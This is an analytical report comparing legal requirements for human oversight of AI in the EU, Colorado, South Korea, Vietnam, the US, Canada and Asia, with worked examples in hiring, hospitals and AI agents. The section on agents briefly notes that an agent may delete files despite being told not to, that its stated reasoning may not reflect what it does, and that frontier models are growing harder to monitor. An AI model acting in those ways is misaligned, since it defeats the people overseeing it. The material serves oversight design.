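In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has gained time without dealing with excessive demands on high-risk systems. Her criticism is largely right for hiring tools, since the same duties will still apply, just sixteen months later. It is less convincing for products and machinery, where the Act's oversight rules may apply only in part or through another law.

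The opposite objection is that the changes reduce protection, although the preamble presents them as not doing so. Someone rejected by a badly supervised tool in early 2027 will not benefit from duties that start that December. The exemption for older systems could prolong this gap for years. It also gives providers a reason to put products on the market before the deadline and avoid redesigning them, even if a redesign would make them easier to oversee.

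Companies were also waiting for guidance on the duties themselves. The Commission had planned guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The classification draft of May 2026 described such guidelines as still to come. The July amendment requires the Commission to cover Article 26 explicitly but sets no deadline.

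### When human review removes a label

Article 50 uses human review for a different purpose, to exempt some published text from a disclosure rule. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose if they used AI to generate or manipulate it. The rule does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The amendment did not change this exception.

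Suppose a town council uses a chatbot to write a notice about contaminated tap water. If the council publishes the draft without review, it must tell readers that AI generated it. If an official checks the notice first and the council takes editorial responsibility, it can leave out the label. The article does not specify how thorough the review must be, so the official might compare every figure with the laboratory's report or only correct the spelling. If the notice has no label, readers will not know which kind of review took place.

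The exception is for published text, so a realistic fake video of the mayor would not qualify. The chatbot's provider still has a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on the disclosure duties on 20 July.

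Across these provisions, the Act gives very different answers to the five questions about a human control requirement:

| Question | High-risk systems | Biometric matches | Text on public matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | The system's intended purpose | Acting on a match | Publishing AI-generated text without a label |
| Who is the human? | Someone competent, trained, supported and with authority | At least two competent, trained people with authority | Not specified |
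| What may they do? | Disregard, reverse or stop | Confirm or reject the match | Review or edit the text |
| When do they act? | While the system is in use | Before anyone acts on the match | Before publication |
| What proves it? | Technical documentation and system logs | Logs that identify the people who checked | Not specified |

### A CV-screening tool, from design to rota

A hypothetical hotel group receives 900 job applications a week. It wants to buy a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and proposes a shortlist. The tool evaluates job applicants, so it is high-risk, and it profiles them, so the provider can't claim an exemption. In this example, the tool first goes on sale in 2028, after the duties apply.

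The provider first designs the recruiter's screen. The recruiter reads the CV and records a provisional yes, no or unsure before the screen shows the tool's score and the parts of the CV that raised or lowered it. If the tool can't read a document properly, it displays "not scored" instead of a low number. The tool sends a rejection only after a recruiter confirms it, and a button allows the application to be reopened afterwards.

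The provider also builds two stop controls, one for a single vacancy and one for the whole tool. Both halt outgoing messages and move unfinished applications to a manual queue. An alert appears if the share of applicants shortlisted for a vacancy falls below half its usual level. In the instructions, the provider explains which CV formats cause problems and reports that recruiters in its tests took an average of six minutes per application.

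The hotel group then decides who holds which power:

| Person | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Disregard a score, shortlist anyone, reopen a rejection | Change the tool's settings |
| Oversight lead, or a deputy | Stop the tool without asking anyone | Restart it alone |
| Head of recruitment | Restart the tool with the lead's agreement, assign more staff | Order recruiters to follow the scores |
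| Provider's engineer | Find and repair faults | Restart the tool or change the selection criteria without the group's consent |

The lead needs the power to stop the tool without anyone else's approval, because a fault may appear when the head of recruitment is away. Restarting can wait until both of them agree. The lead's agreement is needed because the head of recruitment has vacancies to fill and may be tempted to switch the tool back on too early.

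Reading 900 applications a week at six minutes each takes 90 hours. If a recruiter can read carefully for 25 hours a week, the group needs four recruiters, who together have 100 hours. When one is on holiday, the other three have 75 hours, and 150 applications go unread that week. The group can train a fifth person as cover or let those applicants wait. It should not let the tool reject them, and it should write this into the policy before the first busy week.

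The rota also has to cover the lead. Either the lead or the deputy is on duty from Monday to Friday, 8 am to 6 pm. The tool may score applications at night and over the weekend, but recruiters can't confirm rejections then. This avoids paying for a weekend shift, but people who apply on a Friday evening wait longer for a reply.

One Wednesday, the alert shows that the tool has shortlisted only 2 of 60 applicants for kitchen jobs, when 12 would be normal. The lead opens ten low-scoring CVs and finds they all came through the same job site, which has just changed its template. The tool is skipping the work experience section. The lead stops using the tool for that vacancy, and recruiters read all 60 applications by hand, which takes six hours. The group tells the provider about the problem.

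It also has to decide whether to inform the authority. If the job site specialises in placing people with disabilities, a misread template could amount to discrimination and put their fundamental rights at risk, even though it may look like an ordinary software fault. The lead should record what the affected applicants have in common, as well as which file format failed.

The group could meet its AI Act duties with fewer people. Article 14 does not require anyone to read every CV, so the lead might spend nine hours a week checking one application in ten, or 90 in total. The tool would then reject most unsuccessful applicants by itself. Under the GDPR, those rejections would be solely automated decisions, so the group would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The group therefore needs the four recruiters mainly because of data protection law, and the lead, the alert and the stop controls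 because of the AI Act.

If the group also wants to check whether its recruiters are doing their job, it should be careful about buying another AI system for this. In one of the European Commission's examples, software looks for inconsistent hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. This is profiling, so the software can't benefit from the exemption. A manager could instead reread 20 files a month without raising this problem.

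### Can anyone check that oversight is effective?

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but gives no measure of effectiveness. This is most difficult with automation bias, a concept that comes from outside the law. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard it would be to enforce a duty to enable overseers' awareness of this bias. For example, even if an authority can establish that a warning was on the screen, it cannot easily establish that a recruiter still had it in mind after reading more than a hundred CVs that week.

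Other parts of Article 14 are easier to check. An inspector can press the stop button and see whether messages keep going out, ask five recruiters what a score of 70 means, or watch one try to reopen a rejection. An authority can therefore enforce much of the article without a general definition of "effective". Harmonised standards may eventually supply some of the missing tests.

It is harder to show that people with the right tools catch mistakes. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". Planting known errors in the queue would measure how often reviewers catch them, but a poor result would not by itself prove that the provider had broken Article 14, which is about what the system's design enables. The provider could reply that the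 employer allowed two minutes per CV instead of six.

### Provider or deployer?

The provider designs the overseer's screen, and the deployer decides how many files each overseer handles in a day. Both decisions can cause automation bias, but the Act's only express duty about the bias concerns how the provider supplies the system. Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of duties asymmetric, and find that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Summaries of the Act also disagree about who is responsible, with the IAPP article describing it as the deployer's task to keep overseers aware of the bias.

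There is a good case for putting most of the burden on providers. They know how the system fails, and one improvement to the interface helps every customer. A family hotel with one part-time recruiter can't test a model or redesign its interface. Deployers, however, control workload, targets and promotion. If a recruiter's bonus depends on filling vacancies within ten days, no interface will make them read applications slowly. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the person overseeing the system "needs a real job", and only the employer can provide that.

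The provider's instructions connect the two sets of duties. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff but requires them to use the system as instructed. If the instructions require six minutes per CV and a limit of 50 CVs per person per day, a hotel that allows two minutes is breaking them. A breach is much harder to show when the instructions require only "appropriate human review". Providers have a commercial reason to choose the vaguer wording, because a competing system advertised as needing one minute per CV will look cheaper to run.

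Enforcement may also be divided. If one company develops both a hiring tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises that company, while a national authority supervises an unrelated employer that uses the tool. If recruiters miss obvious errors, the AI Office might examine the tool's interface and the national authority the employer's staffing schedule, and each could find the part it examined acceptable. The employer can reduce this risk by writing into the contract the time per file, the daily limit and the kind of staff the provider used in its tests, so that either authority can compare them with actual practice.

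## Finding out what other countries' rules require

An organisation that meets the EU AI Act's oversight duties may have further duties in some countries but not in others. The governments of Colorado and Japan both endorse human control, but they place different requirements on lenders. From January 2027, a lender in Colorado will usually have to offer applicants a fresh review if its software contributed to their refusal. A lender in Japan can disregard the government's AI guidelines without risking a fine under them.

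### Statutes in South Korea, Colorado and Vietnam

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The act requires human control of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that are used in listed areas and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These areas include healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. CSET's English translation of the act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, also lists student assessment in schools.

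Businesses decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact and can ask the science minister to confirm it, as the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim explains. Under the draft decree, the minister would consider the area of use and how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are, according to Chambers. The newspaper Asia Business Daily reports that the minister would reply within 30 days.

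Press reports from January 2026 suggest that the government reads the category narrowly. Officials described high-impact AI as fully automated systems and indicated that no service in the country yet qualified. On that reading, a business could avoid the duty to supervise a system by having a person approve its outputs, which would not exempt it under the EU AI Act.

A business that offers high-impact AI must ensure "human management and supervision". According to the law firm Baker Botts, this involves deciding when and how people can intervene, installing ways to interrupt the system and roll back its actions, scheduling inspections, and training staff in the system's limits and when to escalate a problem. The business must also name a responsible manager. The duty to assess the effect on fundamental rights is weaker, because operators need only "make efforts" to do so, according to the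 law firm Cooley (2026).

The date of the Korean text matters because CSET translated the law as parliament first passed it, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists amending acts from October 2025 and January 2026. The changes do not seem to have affected human supervision. According to the news service MLex, parliament left the contested rules on regulation and penalties unchanged. A revised decree that the government approved in July 2026 mainly concerns public procurement, start-ups and support for vulnerable groups (MLex, *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act*, 2026).

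Colorado's legislature passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 and warns that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

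The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. The law applies to a tool if its output "materially influences" the decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Colorado's law still applies when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, as long as the tool guides or assists that person. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) published examples with the proposed rules in August. In one, a tool does not recommend a software developer for promotion. Two people review the recommendation, but the employer must still tell her that it used an automated system and why she did not get the promotion.

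After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The person affected can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider available, relevant primary evidence, such as an applicant's bank statements, and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors that produced it. California's test for human involvement does not explicitly ban defaulting to the output.

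The law's exclusions are easy to miss. The law covers public benefits, but it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. If the hypothetical benefits office were in Denver, it could argue that the law doesn't cover its fraud score, even though a high score stops a family's payments.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the August proposals would bar the original decision-maker and that person's subordinates from acting as the reviewer "whenever feasible". Another firm, Seyfarth, adds that the reviewer would have to be able to conduct the review without the tool's help.

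Businesses have objected to parts of a revised draft from 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override, and that the draft goes too far. The first claim is wrong, because the statute also requires the reviewer to look at primary evidence, understand the output and not default to it.

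Crenshaw has a better argument about how the draft would establish that a tool influenced a decision. If a clerk looks at the tool's output on an applicant and then reaches the same result, the rules would presume material influence, although a careful clerk might have refused the applicant anyway. Crenshaw warns that employers would have less reason to pay for careful review. But the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, such as a provisional decision that the clerk recorded before seeing the score. Applicants could hardly obtain such evidence themselves, so the draft puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which can.

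Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. One of its principles is that people must keep control of AI and be able to intervene in all its decisions and behaviour. Read literally, this would cover even film recommendations, but the law's specific duties are narrower and fall mainly on high-risk systems. Suppliers of these systems must design them so that people can supervise and intervene, and must keep technical files and logs. The law does not specify who should supervise or how quickly they should act. Systems that were already operating in healthcare, education or finance have until September 2027 to comply.

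### Rules governments set for themselves

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, so the main federal rules on human control are instructions to agencies. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies run, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, a label Korea also uses but defines differently. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

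An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using a system that does not comply. Their chief AI officers can waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. A second memo, in December 2025, set conditions on buying language models but did not replace the first.

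"Principal basis" is a higher threshold than Colorado's. If an official weighs an AI score equally with an interview, a medical report and a work history, the agency could say the score is not a principal basis for the decision. In Colorado, a quarter of the weight would almost certainly be more than trivial, leaving only the question of whether the score affected the outcome.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, gives federal departments a clearer rule about when a person must decide. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under. At Levels I and II, where effects are small or moderate and usually reversible, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the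 final decision.

In the benefits office, a payment that stops for two days might be Level II, while a refusal that causes a family to lose its home would be Level III or IV. Drafters in other countries could borrow this method because it reserves reviewers' time for decisions where a mistake does lasting damage.

The questionnaire's weakness is that the department scores its own system and gets credit for other safeguards. The answers produce a percentage score, and Level III starts at 51 per cent. If the department scores at least 80 per cent on measures to reduce risk, such as consultation and data checks, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the result. A system with a score of 55 would then drop to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. Good data checks may reduce the number of wrong refusals, but they do not help a family that is wrongly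 refused. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least see how a system reached its level.

### Guidance in Australia, Japan, India and China

Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, from October 2025, lists "maintain human control" as one of six practices for organisations. Under the guidance, organisations should have ways to intervene while a system is running, train the people who oversee it and decide in advance what would justify switching it off permanently. The guidance is voluntary. *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, records that the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses in 2024. The government's December 2025 plan relied on existing laws instead.

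A 2024 Australian policy gave each federal agency 90 days to name an official accountable for AI and six months to publish a statement on how it uses the technology. The appointment establishes who answers for a system, which is useful after something goes wrong. But the official may never see an individual decision, so the appointment alone does not meet a human control requirement.

Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first issued in 2024, treat human judgement partly as a matter of fairness. Under the guidelines, businesses should consider involving a person at appropriate times so that AI alone does not make a decision that could be unfair. Each business decides when those times are. India's *AI Governance Guidelines*, from November 2025, place human oversight under "People First", one of seven principles. Another is "Innovation over Restraint", and the guidelines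 give companies no test for choosing between the two principles if human review would slow down a product.

In China, a standards committee backed by the country's internet regulator published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. The framework calls for people to have ultimate control of AI systems, make decisions at key points, and be able to cut a system off in extreme situations. It is not a law, and CADE reports that China has stopped work on a single AI statute in favour of rules for particular sectors. Companies still have a strong reason to follow the framework, because the regulator that supports it also enforces binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

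### A treaty that is not yet in force

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The treaty had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan (Council of Europe, 2026). Signing shows an intention to join, but only ratification commits a government to the treaty.

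The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed no other ratification on 23 October. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more governments had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

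Under the treaty, governments must have oversight requirements that fit the context and risks, and effective procedural safeguards for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects. The treaty does not require a person to approve or review any particular decision. Governments also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly, the EU will rely on the AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". So companies will still find their duties in national law after the treaty takes effect.

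### The texts side by side

The table covers human control only, and "not specified" means that the text leaves the answer to the organisation.

| Text and legal force | What triggers the duty? | Who is the human? | What may they do? | When do they act? | What proves it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South Korea**, AI Basic Act: statute, in force | Offering high-impact AI | Trained staff and a named manager | Intervene, interrupt, roll back | During use | Documents on safety measures |
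| **Colorado**, SB 26-189: statute, from January 2027 | An adverse decision that a tool materially influenced | Trained reviewer with authority | Approve, modify or override | After the decision, on request | Records kept for three years |
| **Vietnam**, AI law: statute, in force | Supplying or using a high-risk system | Not specified | Supervise and intervene | During use | Technical file and logs |
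| **United States**, M-25-21: binds federal agencies | AI as a principal basis for a significant decision | Trained operators; a reviewer for appeals | Intervene; reconsider the decision | During use; on appeal | Impact assessment |
| **Canada**, directive: binds federal departments | A decision at impact Level III or IV | An official | Make the final decision | Before it takes effect | Published impact assessment |
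| **Australia**, adoption guidance: voluntary | Using AI | Trained overseers | Intervene; retire the system | During use | Not specified |
| **Japan**, business guidelines: voluntary | A risk of unfair results | Not specified | Apply their own judgement | "Appropriate" times | Not specified |
| **India**, governance guidelines: voluntary | Not specified | Not specified | Oversee | Not specified | Not specified |
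| **China**, safety framework: voluntary | Key points in a system's operation | Not specified | Make the final decision; cut the system off | At those points; in extreme situations | Not specified |
| **Council of Europe**, convention: not in force | AI activities that may affect human rights | Each state decides | Each state decides | Each state decides | Reports by states |

Of the texts here, only Canada's always requires a person in the loop, and that requirement applies only at its two highest levels. Most of the others let a system run while a person monitors it, or let it decide as long as a review is available afterwards.

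### An appeal or a supervisor

Colorado lets people request a review of decisions that go against them, while South Korea requires businesses to supervise their AI systems, and these rules catch different mistakes. Suppose a software update wrongly lowers the scores of 200 loan applicants, and ten of them ask for a review. Under Colorado's law, a good reviewer would correct those ten decisions. The right to review doesn't require the lender to look for the other 190 applicants, though a sensible lender would ask why ten complaints had the same cause.

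A Korean supervisor should notice that refusals have jumped, interrupt the system and roll back the update, which would help all 200. But if a system misjudges one applicant because of an unusual career, the overall figures barely change and the supervisor has no reason to open the file, so that applicant needs an appeal. The US memo calls for agencies to have both kinds of control. A drafter who can include only one should consider which kind of mistake is more likely and whether the people affected would know to complain.

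The texts also differ on whose interests the human is meant to protect. Colorado's reviewer comes closest to being an advocate for the applicant, because the applicant requests the review and the reviewer must consider the evidence. But the organisation that made the decision also designates the reviewer. The proposed bar on subordinates serving as reviewers would help, since few employees want to tell their manager that a refusal was wrong. The statute would still not provide an advocate, so an applicant who wanted one would have to bring a lawyer, a union official or a relative.

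In South Korea and Vietnam, human control mainly means control by businesses, which use it to keep their systems safe. In China, it can also mean control by the state. According to CADE, providers whose recommendation services could shape public opinion must register with the authorities and disclose technical details. An official who can order a company to change its algorithm has control over AI, but that control does little to help a job applicant the algorithm has ranked last.

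### "Where feasible" and "commercially reasonable"

Almost every text limits its human control requirement with a phrase such as "when appropriate". Some limit is unavoidable, because systems such as automatic emergency braking must act faster than a person can, but the wording determines what kind of excuse an organisation can give for not providing human control.

Colorado changed the condition under which companies must provide human review on appeal. Its 2024 law required review "if technically feasible", which it nearly always is for a decision about a loan or a job, because a person can read the file. Its 2026 law requires review "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company can now argue that a review is possible but costs too much.

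If a lender refuses 500 people a year, one in ten asks for a review, and each review takes half an hour of a clerk's time at 60 dollars an hour, the reviews cost 1,500 dollars a year, which would be hard to call unreasonable. At the same rates, a large online lender with 200,000 refusals would face 20,000 reviews at a cost of 600,000 dollars. Each review still costs 30 dollars, but the larger total will seem more persuasive in a letter to the attorney general.

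The August proposals would make the excuse harder to abuse. Organisations would have to consider how serious and reversible the harm is, what a review could add, their own size and capacity, the cost, and whether qualified reviewers are available. The big lender's size would count partly against it, because a company that can process 200,000 refusals can probably hire reviewers. Seyfarth reports that the proposals would also create a presumption in favour of review if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need.

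South Korea words some of its other duties more softly. According to Chambers, a business must have a plan for explaining results "within technically feasible limits". A supplier may therefore have to explain less about a complicated model than a simple one, which gives it little reason to choose a model that the model's supervisors can understand.

A drafter who needs to allow exceptions to human review can help keep them from becoming normal practice by naming who decides that review is not feasible, listing what they must consider, and requiring them to record the reason. "Human review where feasible" does none of this. A better clause would be "The head of claims may suspend human review for up to five days during a system failure and must record why."

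### Penalties, deadlines and staff

Breaking Colorado's law counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries civil penalties of up to 20,000 dollars per violation under the state's consumer protection law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, an organisation gets 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general considers it fixable, unless the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The privacy group EPIC criticises the law for its many exemptions and for not letting people sue companies under it.

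The legislature gave the attorney general's department 46,190 dollars for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra post, or two days a week, to supervise lenders, employers, landlords and schools across a state of about six million people. The department can also use existing staff, but Crenshaw reports that it has already indicated it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complains that the phrase does not bind the department and that businesses cannot plan around it. Applicants have more to worry about, because a company that carelessly gives everyone a 40-second review may be committing a violation that is neither egregious nor intentional.

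In South Korea, if a business neglects human supervision, the ministry can investigate and order it to correct the problem. A business that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the government planned a guidance period before imposing fines. The government later set this period at a minimum of one year. A commentary published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argued that the draft decree had made the law's regulatory duties "largely symbolic" by delaying their consequences and narrowing their reach. That is fair about the fine, which for a large supplier is less than the cost of one trained overseer, but it seems too strong for the correction order, which could force a company to take a product apart.

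The US memo may have the most effective sanction for a single system, because an agency must switch off a high-impact tool that does not comply. That sanction depends on agencies enforcing the rule against themselves. Canada similarly relies on its departments to enforce its rules internally, with oversight from the Treasury Board. Voluntary guidance such as Australia's becomes enforceable only if it is written into a contract.

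Contracts can also weaken a statute, and Colorado has blocked one way of doing this. If an automated decision leads to a discrimination claim, the developer and the organisation that used the tool are each liable for their own share of the fault. A contract term that makes one pay for the other's discrimination is generally void, so a supplier cannot sell a tool that nobody can properly review and use the contract to pass its liability to customers.

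### One list of patients, three sets of rules

A hypothetical hospital has 40 patients waiting for a heart valve operation and 12 operating slots a month. A tool ranks the patients by how much they are likely to benefit. The hospital's policy is that "a clinician reviews the ranking". One patient is ranked 31st because the tool failed to load her scans from another hospital. With the scans, she would be eighth. The mistake delays her operation from the first month to the third.

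**In a private hospital in Denver**, Colorado's law would give her no right to a human review of her place on the waiting list for her operation, even though the law covers healthcare. It exempts healthcare providers that are subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and operate from within the state. It also exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. The hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. But if it used a similar tool to decide whether she qualified for discounted care, it would have to tell her how to request human review, where applicable.

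The exemption does not protect a provider that treats Coloradans online from another state, but the law still might not help the patient. It counts a decision as adverse if the decision denies or materially restricts access to a service, and it mentions delay only in connection with prices and other terms. The provider could reply that she will still get her treatment, only later. It would also have 30 days to tell her about the decision, and by then the first month's slots would be gone.

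**In a federal veterans' hospital in the same city**, M-25-21 would apply. The memo presumes that AI used for diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact. Unless it had a waiver, the hospital would have to test the tool, train the clinicians who use it and provide suitable oversight. It should also give her a timely review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. To be timely, the review would have to happen before the hospital finalizes the month's list. The memo doesn't specify a number of days, so the hospital should set one.

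**A hospital in Seoul** would first need to find out whether it has any duty at all. According to Shin & Kim, the Act places obligations on companies that develop AI and on those that provide products or services using it. A hospital that buys the tool to organise its own list might count only as a user, leaving the supplier responsible for supervision. If the tool is a digital medical product, the supplier may be able to meet its duties by complying with the law on those products instead. If clinicians always make the final choice, the tool might not count as high-impact under the government's narrow reading.

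If the supervision duty applies, someone at the supplier should notice that scans from one hospital are not loading, stop the tool and fix it. That would protect later patients, but the duty does not require anyone to find this patient and move her up the list. Korean data protection law separately gives people some rights over fully automated decisions.

The hospital's sentence about a clinician would look equally good in all three places. To protect the patient, the policy would have to require a cardiologist to confirm that each file is complete before the list becomes final, and let the cardiologist move anyone up or down and record the reason. At five minutes each, 40 files would take three hours and 20 minutes a month.

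## Setting approval points for AI agents

Most human control requirements assume that someone can identify a decision and a moment before it takes effect. Both are hard to identify when an AI agent does the work. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office replaces its fraud score with an agent that handles whole claims. For each claim, the agent opens the file, looks up the claimant's earnings, emails an employer about a missing payslip, updates the record, and releases or stops the payment. It takes 2,000 actions a day across all its claims.

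### One decision, many steps

A caseworker who approves only an agent's final action, such as stopping a payment, may not see a mistake the agent made many steps earlier. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes an agent that queries a database badly, receives incomplete data, treats it as complete and carries out the wrong tasks. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time.

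Approving each step separately has a different weakness, because harm can come from a combination of steps. The agent may have good reason to read a medical report and to email an employer. But if the email discloses an illness from the report, a reviewer who saw only a request to "send email to employer" would probably have approved sending it.

It can also be unclear which step the law covers. The AEPD tells organisations to consider whether an agent's actions are automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Stopping a benefit clearly could be one. After the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, an earlier step, such as a note in the file that the claimant "probably has undeclared income", might also count if the office relies heavily on the note.

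### What governments advise

Singapore launched its guidance on AI agents in January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends that organisations instead choose the points that require a person's approval, audit whether those approvals work, and use automated monitoring for the rest.

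The framework describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action the agent proposes to a person observing what the agent does, perhaps only by auditing the log afterwards. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Spain's AEPD uses almost the same four levels in guidance published on 18 February 2026. Both texts cite the same academic paper on agent autonomy, so the similarity probably comes from a shared source rather than from two regulators reaching the same answer independently. The Spanish guidance adds that the level of autonomy is a design decision of the organisation responsible for the data. A benefits office therefore can't excuse an unsupervised agent by saying the supplier delivered it that way.

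In France, the data protection authority and the government's advisory council on digital technology raised the possibility of stronger transparency rules or a legal requirement for human validation of the most critical decisions (CNIL and CIANum, 2026).

Three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, according to China's State Council. In Geopolitechs' analysis, the guidelines distinguish between decisions that must stay under direct human control, decisions that an agent may take with the user's authorisation, and decisions that it may take alone. The guidelines also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, according to a translation by Sinocism, so some of this advice could become binding. The security checklist from Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD, 2026) draws on a guide that a mainland Chinese standards committee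 published a month earlier.

The March 2026 version of Japan's AI guidelines for business is still voluntary, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026). The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that, for agents, the guidelines recommend keeping permissions as narrow as possible and including mechanisms that bring in human judgement.

### Approve, log or forbid

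IMDA recommends that a human approve an agent's action if it is high-stakes, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments; unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median; or of a kind the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

These categories are a sensible start, but an office that applied them literally would soon be overwhelmed. Nobody can unsend a letter, yet a reminder to send in a payslip does little damage if it goes out by mistake. The benefits office might divide up its agent's work like this:

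| Action | Times a day | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or look up a record | 1,500 | Log it |
| Update notes or draft a letter | 340 | Log it; a caseworker checks a sample each week |
| Send a standard reminder | 120 | Log it; fixed wording, at most one a week per claimant |
| Stop a payment, change bank details or send any other letter | 40 | A caseworker approves first |
| Delete a file or change its own permissions | 0 | Blocked |

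Approving each day's 120 reminders would take six hours at three minutes each. Setting the wording in advance removes most of the risk without anyone having to review each reminder.

Logging alone is enough when the office can undo a mistake and will find it in time. Dayos, a company in the Singaporean framework, lets its agent handle 60 per cent of support tickets by itself, including password resets. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, which is acceptable because each action is reversible. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30 per cent, and people handle the riskiest 10 per cent, such as security changes, without the agent. An audit every two weeks would be too slow for a stopped benefit. The office could restart the payment with one click, but the family might miss its rent in the meantime.

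A rule must also specify how long an approval lasts. In Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. The system prompts the user again if a later command looks suspicious. Without such a check, one hasty approval could authorise hundreds of actions over the following days.

IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and a written justification for high-risk approvals. It also warns that an agent's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does. This problem may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The caseworker's screen should therefore show the payslip and bank record as well as the agent's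 summary of them.

### Limits set in advance

IMDA recommends giving each agent only the data and tools its task requires, and generally no more access than the person who authorises it. This reduces what the agent can misuse. IMDA also favours limits enforced by the surrounding software over instructions in the agent's prompt. Read-only access, for example, stops an agent from deleting files, which it might otherwise do despite being told not to.

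Spending caps work the same way. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director chooses which records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Hardware outside the agent's control blocks anything beyond those limits.

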